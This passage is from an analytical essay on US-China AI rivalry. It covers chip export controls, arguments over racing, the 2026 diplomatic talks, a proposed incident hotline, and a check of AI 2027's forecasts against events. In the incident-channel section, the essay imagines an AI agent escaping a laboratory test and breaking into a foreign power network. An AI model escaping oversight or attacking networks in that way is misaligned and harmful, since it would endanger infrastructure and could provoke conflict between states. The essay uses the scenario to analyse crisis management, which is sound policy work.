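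BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as a sign that the agencies were divided. Like the June order to Anthropic, the rule contradicts Commerce's earlier advice on remote use. BIS had even supported a bill to give it power over remote use, but it now claims that its 2023 rules already banned these rentals. Chinese companies that rented chips believing this was legal have good reason to doubt that any American supply is secure.

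China's Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. The security dilemma applies here because Washington considered the rule a fix to an existing control, while Beijing took it as a new threat.

### How much the controls have slowed China

Nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have built without the controls, so all estimates of the delay are indirect. The fullest case that the controls work is Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026). It cites a forecast, based on company plans, that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The forecast may be wrong, and Huawei is not China's only chipmaker, but moderate errors would not close a gap this large.

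Chinese executives also say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Outside estimates of training compute also suggest a shortage. They put every Chinese model released by October 2026 below 10²⁶ operations, a level that some American models had passed in 2025.

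Yet the best Chinese models were not far behind. In May Anthropic estimated that the United States led by "at least several months", which is much less than you would expect from the gap in chips. It attributes the narrow lead to smuggling, rented chips and distillation.

The evidence for smuggling is strong enough to take seriously. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, though the charges alone don't prove that they did it. The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models which suggest that developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. These patterns can at best identify the type of chip, not whether it was smuggled into China or rented abroad.

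Distillation is harder to measure. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, then train their own models on those answers. It can see suspicious use of its own service, but outsiders can't easily work out how much of a Chinese model's skill came from distillation. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because tighter controls would hurt its competitors.

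The controls have probably slowed Chinese laboratories without stopping them from following closely. It is less clear how much the new rule will widen the remaining gap. Jefferies, an investment bank, estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, which suggests that Chinese companies were renting a lot of computing power. Nvidia expects to sell the chips to other customers instead. If it does, American laboratories might gain some of the computing power that Chinese ones lose.

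### Anthropic's case for a lead, and Jeffrey Ding's reply

Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the loopholes remain and China is level or nearly level. Anthropic prefers the first partly because it fears what the Chinese Communist Party would do with the best models. It also argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate.

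Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who wrote *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, replied in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and quotes Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra teams sometimes reduce the danger. But that finding is about the number of teams when each knows only its own capability. When the model's teams know each other's capabilities, safety is Δ/*e*, so a larger lead makes the leader safer, which supports Anthropic's position.

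By the same formula, the controls could also make the leader less safe. Suppose they widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety then falls from 0.40 to 0.375, because enmity grew proportionally more than the lead. Nobody can measure these quantities for real countries. Still, a supporter of the controls has to show that they increase the lead proportionally more than they increase enmity, and Anthropic's paper hardly discusses their effect on enmity.

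Ding's better argument is that AI may be slow to affect national power. He has studied how electricity and other general technologies spread, and found that they took decades to change economies and armies. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so it sees a short period in which a lead would matter enormously. If AI instead takes ten years or more to affect national power, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a reason to hurry. The controls might then give the United States a few years' lead but permanently end its influence over Chinese computing.

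Ding's history is less reassuring to someone who expects AI to automate AI research within a few years, because electricity did not help invent better electricity. Ding accepts that AI could be different, but discusses this only briefly. People therefore disagree about the chip controls largely because they disagree about when AGI, or something like it, will arrive.

Ding also warns that tighter controls will undermine cooperation on safety. One proposal for checking compliance with an AI agreement is to build chips that can report how their owners use them. China is unlikely to accept such chips from a country that is trying to cut off its supply.

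### Whether the controls harden China's resolve

China's effort to make its own chips began well before the first controls. Beijing created its national chip fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 industrial plan a year later. Anthropic uses these dates to argue that the controls have done little to speed up Chinese production.

The dates explain why the state spent money on domestic chips but not why companies bought them. Chinese internet companies had long preferred Nvidia's chips, which were better and came with familiar software. The controls forced some of them to buy from Huawei instead, and the government then directed more buyers to Huawei. Each sale pays for improvements and gives engineers practice with Huawei's software.

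Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the best evidence that its resolve has hardened. In 2026 Washington offered better chips than China could make in quantity, and Chinese companies wanted them, but Beijing turned most of the chips away. Officials may have acted to protect domestic manufacturers or because they no longer trusted American supply. Either way, the offer did not restore China's earlier dependence on American chips. Even after a government lifts an export control, which it can do in a day, its rival will remember that the control can be reimposed.

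There is much less evidence that the controls pushed Beijing towards AGI. More than three years after the first controls, the Five-Year Plan still gave adoption a much higher priority than AGI. So far the controls seem to have made China more determined to have its own chips, which it would want for many purposes, than to reach AGI first.

The chip controls may also have affected how carefully Chinese companies work. Anthropic cites a 2025 count in which only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. This fits the experiment in which players who fell behind took more risks. But the companies may have had other reasons for publishing so few, such as domestic rules that focus on political content, and the count does not show whether they would have published more with more chips.

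### Whether talk of a race creates one

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a state as racing to AGI only if it acts mainly to reach AGI before others do. In July 2025 they saw no such race, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published the weights of many leading models. They feared that American leaders might start a race by insisting that one was under way, because China would then conclude that it had to compete.

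Some of those signs have since weakened. China has proposed requiring licences to export its largest models, and the United States has restricted renting out chips as well as selling them. But several leading Chinese laboratories still publish their weights, and Congress has declined to fully fund even the Genesis Mission. The two countries are closer to a race than they were in 2025, but they still don't meet the definition of one.

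Talk of a race has changed decisions in Washington. In May 2026, Trump cited America's lead over China when he cancelled the signing of his order on AI testing. OpenAI has used the same argument against limits on using copyrighted material. Both used it to oppose domestic rules, regardless of how Beijing interpreted it.

The effect of American race rhetoric on Beijing is harder to show. If Paul Triolo is right that Chinese leaders increasingly fear an American AGI, speeches in Washington and the Manhattan Project proposal probably contributed to that fear, but so did the chip controls, which Chinese leaders would have noticed even if American officials had said nothing.

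Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won. This matters if one side isn't aiming at AGI. By the narrow definition, the United States could race to AGI alone while China concentrated on putting AI into factories, and the two countries would not be competing to build AGI.

The dangers of a race could arise even if China's leadership gives AGI a low priority, as the American fear of a German atomic bomb showed. American companies and officials cut safety because of what they believe about China, so China's actual goals matter only if the Americans know them and trust the information. Steady commercial progress in China can look much like a race to officials in Washington, because Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek also want AGI and a model built to write software for factories may turn out to be good at hacking.

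The chip controls make this confusion worse because Chinese hospitals, carmakers and banks need the same chips as a laboratory trying to build AGI. Even if an American official restricts the chips only to prevent a Chinese superintelligence, a Chinese official who never planned to build one will see an attempt to keep China poor.

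## Talks between Washington and Beijing on advanced AI

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them in California. They issued no joint statement. Washington said afterwards that it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments set up no body to continue the work, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

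On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the statement. It covers the decision to fire but not the software that detects an incoming missile or advises a commander, and it provides for no inspections. Probably neither country wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war, so they gave up little by agreeing. But the statement was a change for China, which two months earlier had declined to endorse a document containing a similar principle at a summit on military AI in Seoul.

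### The summits of May and September 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI and would set up a protocol to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). His interview is the main evidence for this protocol, and no text of the protocol seems to be public. The two governments did charter boards for trade and investment at the summit.

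The AI talks then became part of the trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the first AI dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it, UDN reports. This arrangement puts the AI talks under two senior officials who already meet regularly, but a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt talks about a runaway AI agent.

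Xi visited Washington a few days later, and this time the two governments published almost identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Both texts establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next session in or by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" where Beijing writes AI, and only the White House reported that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese foreign ministry reported a separate agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries.

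Trump did not regard any of this as a promise to slow down. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China while his country led by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that he said he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject, but in the same remarks called their talks about it long.

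### Shenzhen and the promise about military decisions

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but the published accounts give no details of what, if anything, it will contain on AI.

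The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on something more specific. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement. One is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would require human involvement in a drone's choice of target, while the second would let the drone choose for itself once a general had started the operation.

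VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains either version. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves each recommendation within seconds still counts as "involved". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week after Bessent's interview, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

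Bessent may well be reporting a real conversation, because the promise resembles both the Lima statement and Xi's public remarks. But he was on television presenting the results of a presidential trip. China is willing to put some views on military AI in writing, and that same month it issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting international governance of it, according to El Balad. Until Beijing confirms what Bessent said, it is one official's account of a private meeting, and weaker than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons.

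Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

The second session of the AI dialogue was due in November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN gave the date as 27 November but named no source. By early December, neither government seems to have confirmed that the session took place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

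### How an incident channel could work

The two governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has said only that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Before the September summit, he said the two sides had discussed the risks of agents acting out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48.

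Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American laboratory and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese engineers see an attack from American computers and may conclude that the NSA ordered it. The laboratory stops the agent and tells officials in Washington. The officials tell Beijing that the attack came from a failed test and that no government ordered it, and they list the network addresses to block. This first message would have to arrive within hours, before China retaliated, but a fuller explanation could follow days later.

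Beijing would also have to believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack could blame a runaway agent too. To convince Beijing, Washington might have to share records of what the agent did. Those records could show Chinese specialists how capable the model was and which software flaws it had used, details that Washington would often most want to keep secret.

Other incidents would raise similar problems. The cases below are illustrations, since neither government has published a list.

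| Incident | What the first warning should contain | What the sender would fear to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A company's agent breaks into foreign networks | That no government ordered it; addresses to block | The model's skill and the flaws it used |
| Somebody steals a dangerous model's weights | What the model can do; who may have it | Weak security at the laboratory |
| Criminals use a model for a cyberattack | Likely targets; signs of the attack | How its intelligence agencies found out |
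| A military AI system malfunctions | That its actions are not an attack | A weakness that an enemy could exploit |

Each government would first have to learn of the incident. American laboratories have no general federal duty to report one, so officials in Washington might hear about an escaped agent from the press or from Beijing. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours. Beijing would therefore often know sooner, but its officials might need senior leaders' approval before telling a rival that a Chinese system had gone out of control.

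### Lessons from earlier hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. The link, which operators tested every hour, used teleprinters instead of telephones so that leaders had a written text to translate and consider.

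President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. He told Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to investigate the attack, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. An AI channel between Washington and Beijing would similarly be meant to keep each government from misreading the other's actions.

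The 1963 memorandum specified the equipment, the cable route and how the two sides would handle languages, but the sentences published in September 2026 include no such details. The superpowers also owned their nuclear weapons and knew where they were, whereas private companies run most frontier models. If Washington and Beijing named the responsible offices and exchanged regular test messages, that would be better evidence that the channel works than another summit statement.

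China and the United States already have a military hotline, but its record is poor. Beijing suspended it in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023, but they used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Beijing withdraws contact to show displeasure, so an AI channel could fail in the kind of crisis it is meant for.

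Military contacts have since improved. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication. The memorandum that Beijing announced in September was still unfinished at the start of December, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### China's proposed organisation and the American refusal

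China also wants many countries to write AI rules together. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Xi promoted the idea at that year's APEC summit in South Korea, saying the organisation could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Trump had left the summit before the leaders met.

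The proposed organisation in Shanghai may appeal to countries that can't build frontier models, because it is meant to give them a say in the rules and help with the technology. It would also give China influence over both. China's foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that the United Nations should be the "main channel" for governing AI, but Beijing has not fully explained why another organisation is needed.

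The Trump administration rejects both routes. In February 2025 it refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which China signed. That September the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In Shenzhen, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate the technology, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), an Associated Press report.

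Trump objects to rules that other countries could impose on American companies, but a deal with Xi would leave him in charge of what the United States accepts. His promise of joint guardrails a day later is therefore less contradictory than it looks.

### Shared fear, or image and delay

Optimists think both governments fear losing control of AI enough to make limited agreements. The two countries are rivals, but neither gains if a criminal group uses a stolen model to attack hospitals in both. Either government could warn the other about such a group without giving up much or trusting the other's long-term plans. If the two are in a trust dilemma, where each would hold back if it expected the other to, a reliable channel could also make each more confident that the other will.

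Sceptics also have plenty of evidence. The Geneva talks led to no second meeting, and two months after the September summit the public still did not know who would answer an alert. Semafor found in May that some Americans thought a dialogue could backfire, and that even supporters of a dialogue were wary of trusting China. The disagreement did not follow party lines. Trump says China wants to stop American progress, and Bessent has attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American lead. A country that is behind has a reason to want the leader to slow down, but it can also sincerely fear what the leader is building.

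Chinese officials also have grounds for suspicion. The US Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the rule took effect on the day the leaders met. If Beijing hoped that talks would prevent new controls, they failed. They may have delayed tougher ones. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an aggregator's summary, cites American press reports that Trump had put off stricter chip limits.

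So far the optimists are right only about agreements that require very little of either government. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, and neither has accepted a limit on any model. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin in November, suggested that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be far more useful than a hotline, because it could prevent some incidents. But US officials can't credibly promise Beijing that American laboratories will pass a safety test before each release when American law doesn't require one.

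## Forecasts of a Chinese turn to AGI, compared with what happened

In April 2025, the month Xi told the Politburo to concentrate on chips and applications, a group of American forecasters called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which China nationalises its AI research the following year. It describes how AI might develop into superintelligence, first in steps of a few months and later month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts. They invented two companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, to avoid singling out real ones.

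In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the story's authors tried to describe what they thought most likely on the large questions, including how far governments would get involved, and then added details they knew were individually improbable. They also wrote that their forecast up to the end of 2026 was much better grounded than the rest. It's therefore fair to test the chapter on mid-2026 against events, but not to fault the authors for getting details wrong, such as which power station they chose.

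### How China "wakes up" in the story

By mid-2026 in the story, export controls have left China with about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, including old and smuggled chips. Its best models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The general secretary distrusts software companies and prefers factories, but hawks in the party warn him that China can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he commits the country to it.

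At first the companies only have to share ideas. Over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent and pool their data and chips. The state builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with guarded offices and housing where the researchers will eventually move. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to the site.

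Pooling is not enough, because in the story AI already helps to build better AI. With their own model's help, OpenBrain's researchers make a week and a half's worth of progress each week. Chinese researchers get less help from their weaker models, so they fall further behind. If they stole OpenBrain's model weights, they would get the same help almost at once. Chinese leaders expect to have only one chance at a theft, so they must choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that may be better guarded. They wait, and their spies steal the better model in February 2027.

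Aschenbrenner had forecast a government project in the United States, but in AI 2027 China nationalises its AI research first. The American president considers taking over OpenBrain until technology executives persuade him that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". No one in the scenario makes that argument to the Chinese leader, although in reality, two months before publication, Xi had met private executives to restore their confidence.

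### The numbers behind the forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures compute in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. It projected that the world's stock would grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. China's share would stay at roughly 12 to 14 per cent, but China would devote 90 per cent of its compute to AGI development, giving the national project about 12 per cent of the world total. The leading American company would have about 20 per cent.

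Pooling compute matters because a model's quality depends on how much one project can use, not on how much the country owns. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* makes the same argument with slightly different figures. In it, China has 15 per cent of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of that into one project, while American companies keep theirs separate.

The share of Chinese compute devoted to AGI is the least reliable of these numbers. Dean puts it at 20 per cent for 2024 in one passage and 40 per cent in another, and only the first roughly fits his estimate that Chinese AGI work used 2 or 3 per cent of the world's compute. The later jump to 90 per cent is a political guess that already assumes Beijing will take charge, so it can't count as separate evidence that Beijing will do so.

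His estimate of China's total stock has been more accurate. The story gives China 1.5 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025 and 3 million a year later. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million by the end of 2025. Its middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a total of around 2 million, close to the story's path.

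China's share of the world's AI chips seems to have been smaller than forecast, because other countries bought chips even faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding the middle estimate for smuggling raises it to perhaps 7 or 8 per cent.

A second supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), uses a five-level security scale from RAND. A company at level 3 can keep criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing its weights, and one at level 5 can resist a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Dean expected China to start unifying its companies around mid-2026 and to aim for level 3, mainly for fear of American sabotage. China would reach level 5 in late 2027, a few months before the United States, because one guarded site is easier to protect than many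 data centres.

He did not expect China to become secretive about its methods until 2027, because while Chinese laboratories were behind, they would gain more from sharing ideas with each other than they would lose by helping the Americans. Their openness in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence against the forecast than it first appears.

### The forecast and the public record

The table compares the story with what was publicly known by early December 2026.

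| Subject | Forecast | Public record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' attention | The general secretary commits fully to the AGI race | Xi warns about control of AI; the Five-Year Plan says to "explore" paths to AGI; adoption still comes first | Partly matched |
| Nationalisation | The state begins to merge AI companies into one collective | State investors buy minority stakes; the leading laboratories remain separate competitors | Not seen |
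| Concentration of compute | Nearly half of China's AI compute serves one project | Eight regional hubs; companies build their own clusters | Not seen |
| Restrictions on researchers | Researchers will move to a guarded site | Press reports of travel limits in early 2025; a secret move might not show | Travel limits partly matched; relocation unknowable |
| Theft or copying | Spies plan to steal weights in 2026 and succeed in early 2027 | Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distillation; plans for theft would be secret | Unknowable, and the theft is not yet due |
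| US government involvement | The Pentagon hires OpenBrain in late 2026; officials tighten security in 2027 | Pentagon contracts from 2025; export order and voluntary testing in 2026 | Matched, and earlier than forecast |

The clearest evidence against nationalisation is DeepSeek's ownership. The company, which is the obvious basis for DeepCent, sold shares to state investors in 2026, but its founder kept about two-thirds of it. Alibaba was also planning larger models, which it could hardly train if most new chips were going to a rival.

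DeepSeek's planned cluster at Ulanqab is the nearest real counterpart to the Tianwan site, but it is far smaller. The story counts two million of Huawei's 910C chips as 800,000 H100-equivalents. If DeepSeek's 160,000 Ascend chips are of that type, they amount to about 64,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 4 per cent of what the collective has in the story. Newer chips would raise the figure, but the cluster would still be far smaller.

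The evidence of restrictions on researchers predates the forecast. Early in 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. But a government might impose such restrictions to protect any valuable industry.

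The distillation that Anthropic alleges also differs from the theft in the story, because it only lets a laboratory imitate some of a model's skills, while stealing the weights gives it the model itself.

American officials got seriously involved earlier than the story predicted. In the story, it is February 2027 when they first see a model almost as good as the best human hackers. Anthropic made a stronger claim for Mythos's hacking skill ten months earlier, in April 2026, and officials reacted to that one skill without waiting for AI that could do everything. The story also has OpenBrain and the government drawing steadily closer, but the real administration fought Anthropic in court and then shut off two of its models with an export order.

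The story came close in one small prediction, that in May 2027 Britain's testing institute would know nothing about OpenBrain's best model because the company had promised access only before an external release. The real institute missed its test of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, though it later regained access to new models. The story was less accurate about diplomacy. In its account of August 2027, China wants an arms-control treaty and American diplomats are not interested, but the two governments had in fact agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel by September 2026.

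### What the authors' own grading covers

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. It grades benchmark scores, revenue, compute and the usefulness of AI agents. It contains almost nothing about governments, because AI 2027's chapters on 2025 barely mention them and the chapter on China's awakening falls outside the period graded.

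A defender of the story could use the 65 per cent figure to argue that China's turn is late. The story set the turn in mid-2026, about 15 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, those 15 months of progress would take about 23, which moves the turn to around March 2027. This argument works only if leaders respond to the general level of AI. Washington responded to a particular model, and Beijing already had its own model in DeepSeek R1 and its own warning in Mythos. The figure also predates Mythos.

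In 2021 Kokotajlo forecast that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, according to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. The United States did so in October 2022, nearly two years earlier. He predicted the right policy despite mistiming it, so a missed date alone doesn't show that he is wrong about China. But by late 2026 Chinese policy had not moved far towards nationalisation, and mistiming can explain that only if Beijing changes course soon.

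AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what the forecasters think should happen rather than what they predict. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Three ways to handle a Chinese Mythos

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published the day after Xi's Shanghai speech in July 2026, has a narrower scope than *AI 2027*. It forecasts what Beijing will do when a Chinese laboratory builds a model as good at hacking as Mythos. In its scenario, the laboratory is Z.ai and the model is called GLM 6.

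In the first scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights as usual. Security researchers soon discover what the model can do, and foreign companies rush to use it because it is cheap. The Chinese government accepts the damage from cyberattacks in exchange for commercial success, but officials examine later models more closely before release.

In the second scenario, ministries and large state companies get the model first and use it to repair their own systems. The officials in charge keep evaluating it because nobody wants the blame for releasing it. After months of delay, the public gets a weakened version and foreigners pay for access through an API.

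In the third, the state takes the full model for itself. Z.ai sells a weakened version and looks like an ordinary company, while its best researchers give up their passports and build hacking tools for the government. Other laboratories hand over computing power.

The article identifies its writers by first name and gives a probability from each:

| Writer | Free release | Staged access | Secret state use |
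|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Jordan argues that publishing such a model would benefit many people a little, while the security services would feel the harm directly. He doubts full nationalisation because Xi learned from his earlier crackdown on technology companies that the state can't produce such breakthroughs by itself. This may also be why the Tianwan collective never appeared. Aqib thinks free release is more likely because Moonshot had just published Kimi K3 without visible official interference. Irene points to China's record of secret projects, including its nuclear weapons programme and the hidden industrial cities that Mao Zedong built in the interior.

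The export rules that Beijing proposed in October favour free release, at least on paper, because a company could get an automatic licence to publish its weights. They would also allow staged access, because officials could respond to a company's advance notice by asking for a delay. The restricted list has a separate entry for using AI to find software flaws, so a Chinese model like Mythos might be treated less leniently than an ordinary large model.

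The rules give almost no evidence about secret state use, because an export law does not apply to a model that never leaves a ministry, and Beijing could issue the same rules whether or not it planned to hide its best model.

### Why silence proves little

Irene thinks secret state use is the most likely outcome "even though we won't find out". If she is right, no later event could show it, nor could one show that China has no secret AGI programme. Chinese officials would say little about AGI whether or not they were hiding a programme. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* observes that some foreigners fill this official silence by imagining a hidden Manhattan Project.

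Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a secret programme exists. She thinks officials would be 95 per cent likely to keep quiet if it existed and 90 per cent likely if it didn't, so their silence should raise her estimate only to 10.5 per cent. Now suppose outsiders would have a 60 per cent chance of spotting signs of a real programme, and a 10 per cent chance of seeing such signs if there were no programme. If they look and find nothing, her estimate should fall to about 5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why looking for physical traces is more useful than studying official wording.

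A programme as large as the one in *AI 2027* should leave several:

| Trace | What to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Purchases that no known company accounts for | Smuggling by ordinary businesses |
| Electricity | A very large new site with no commercial owner | Data centres for government services |
| Researchers | Well-known people who stop publishing and travelling | Commercial secrecy; general travel rules |
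| Other laboratories | Companies that lose chips or abandon large models | A national chip shortage |

Trade records are an example of the first kind of evidence. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap suggests smuggling but does not show who has the servers. Epoch's estimates of smuggled compute are also very uncertain, with the high and low estimates differing by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, almost as much as the whole collective uses in the story.

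At the efficiency Dean assumed for 2026, that much equipment would need about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellites can detect a site of that size, but as ChinaTalk points out, they can't show which chips are inside or what the chips are doing. China is also building so many data centres that one more would not stand out.

China would find it hard to hide the researchers on a secret AGI project, because its leading AI researchers are a small group who know each other, and many have colleagues abroad who would notice if several disappeared from view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A halt in publishing is a less reliable sign now, because AI companies also stop publishing to protect their profits.

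Beijing's handling of imported chips is the best evidence against a programme on the scale of the one in *AI 2027*. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 had about 40 per cent as much computing power as the Chinese collective in the story. As Chan points out, a government rushing to AGI would import such chips. That applies to a secret programme too, since Beijing could have let them in and passed them off as meeting ordinary commercial demand.

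None of this rules out the smaller-scale secrecy in ChinaTalk's third scenario. If a commercial laboratory has already trained the model, the state needs only a copy and enough chips to run it, which would leave almost no trace in trade figures or satellite photographs. In the scenario, parts of the deal between Z.ai and the government leak to the press, but outsiders have no proof that the model is exceptional. Less prepared countries then suffer cyberattacks, and officials in Brussels worry about blackmail but are not sure who is behind it.
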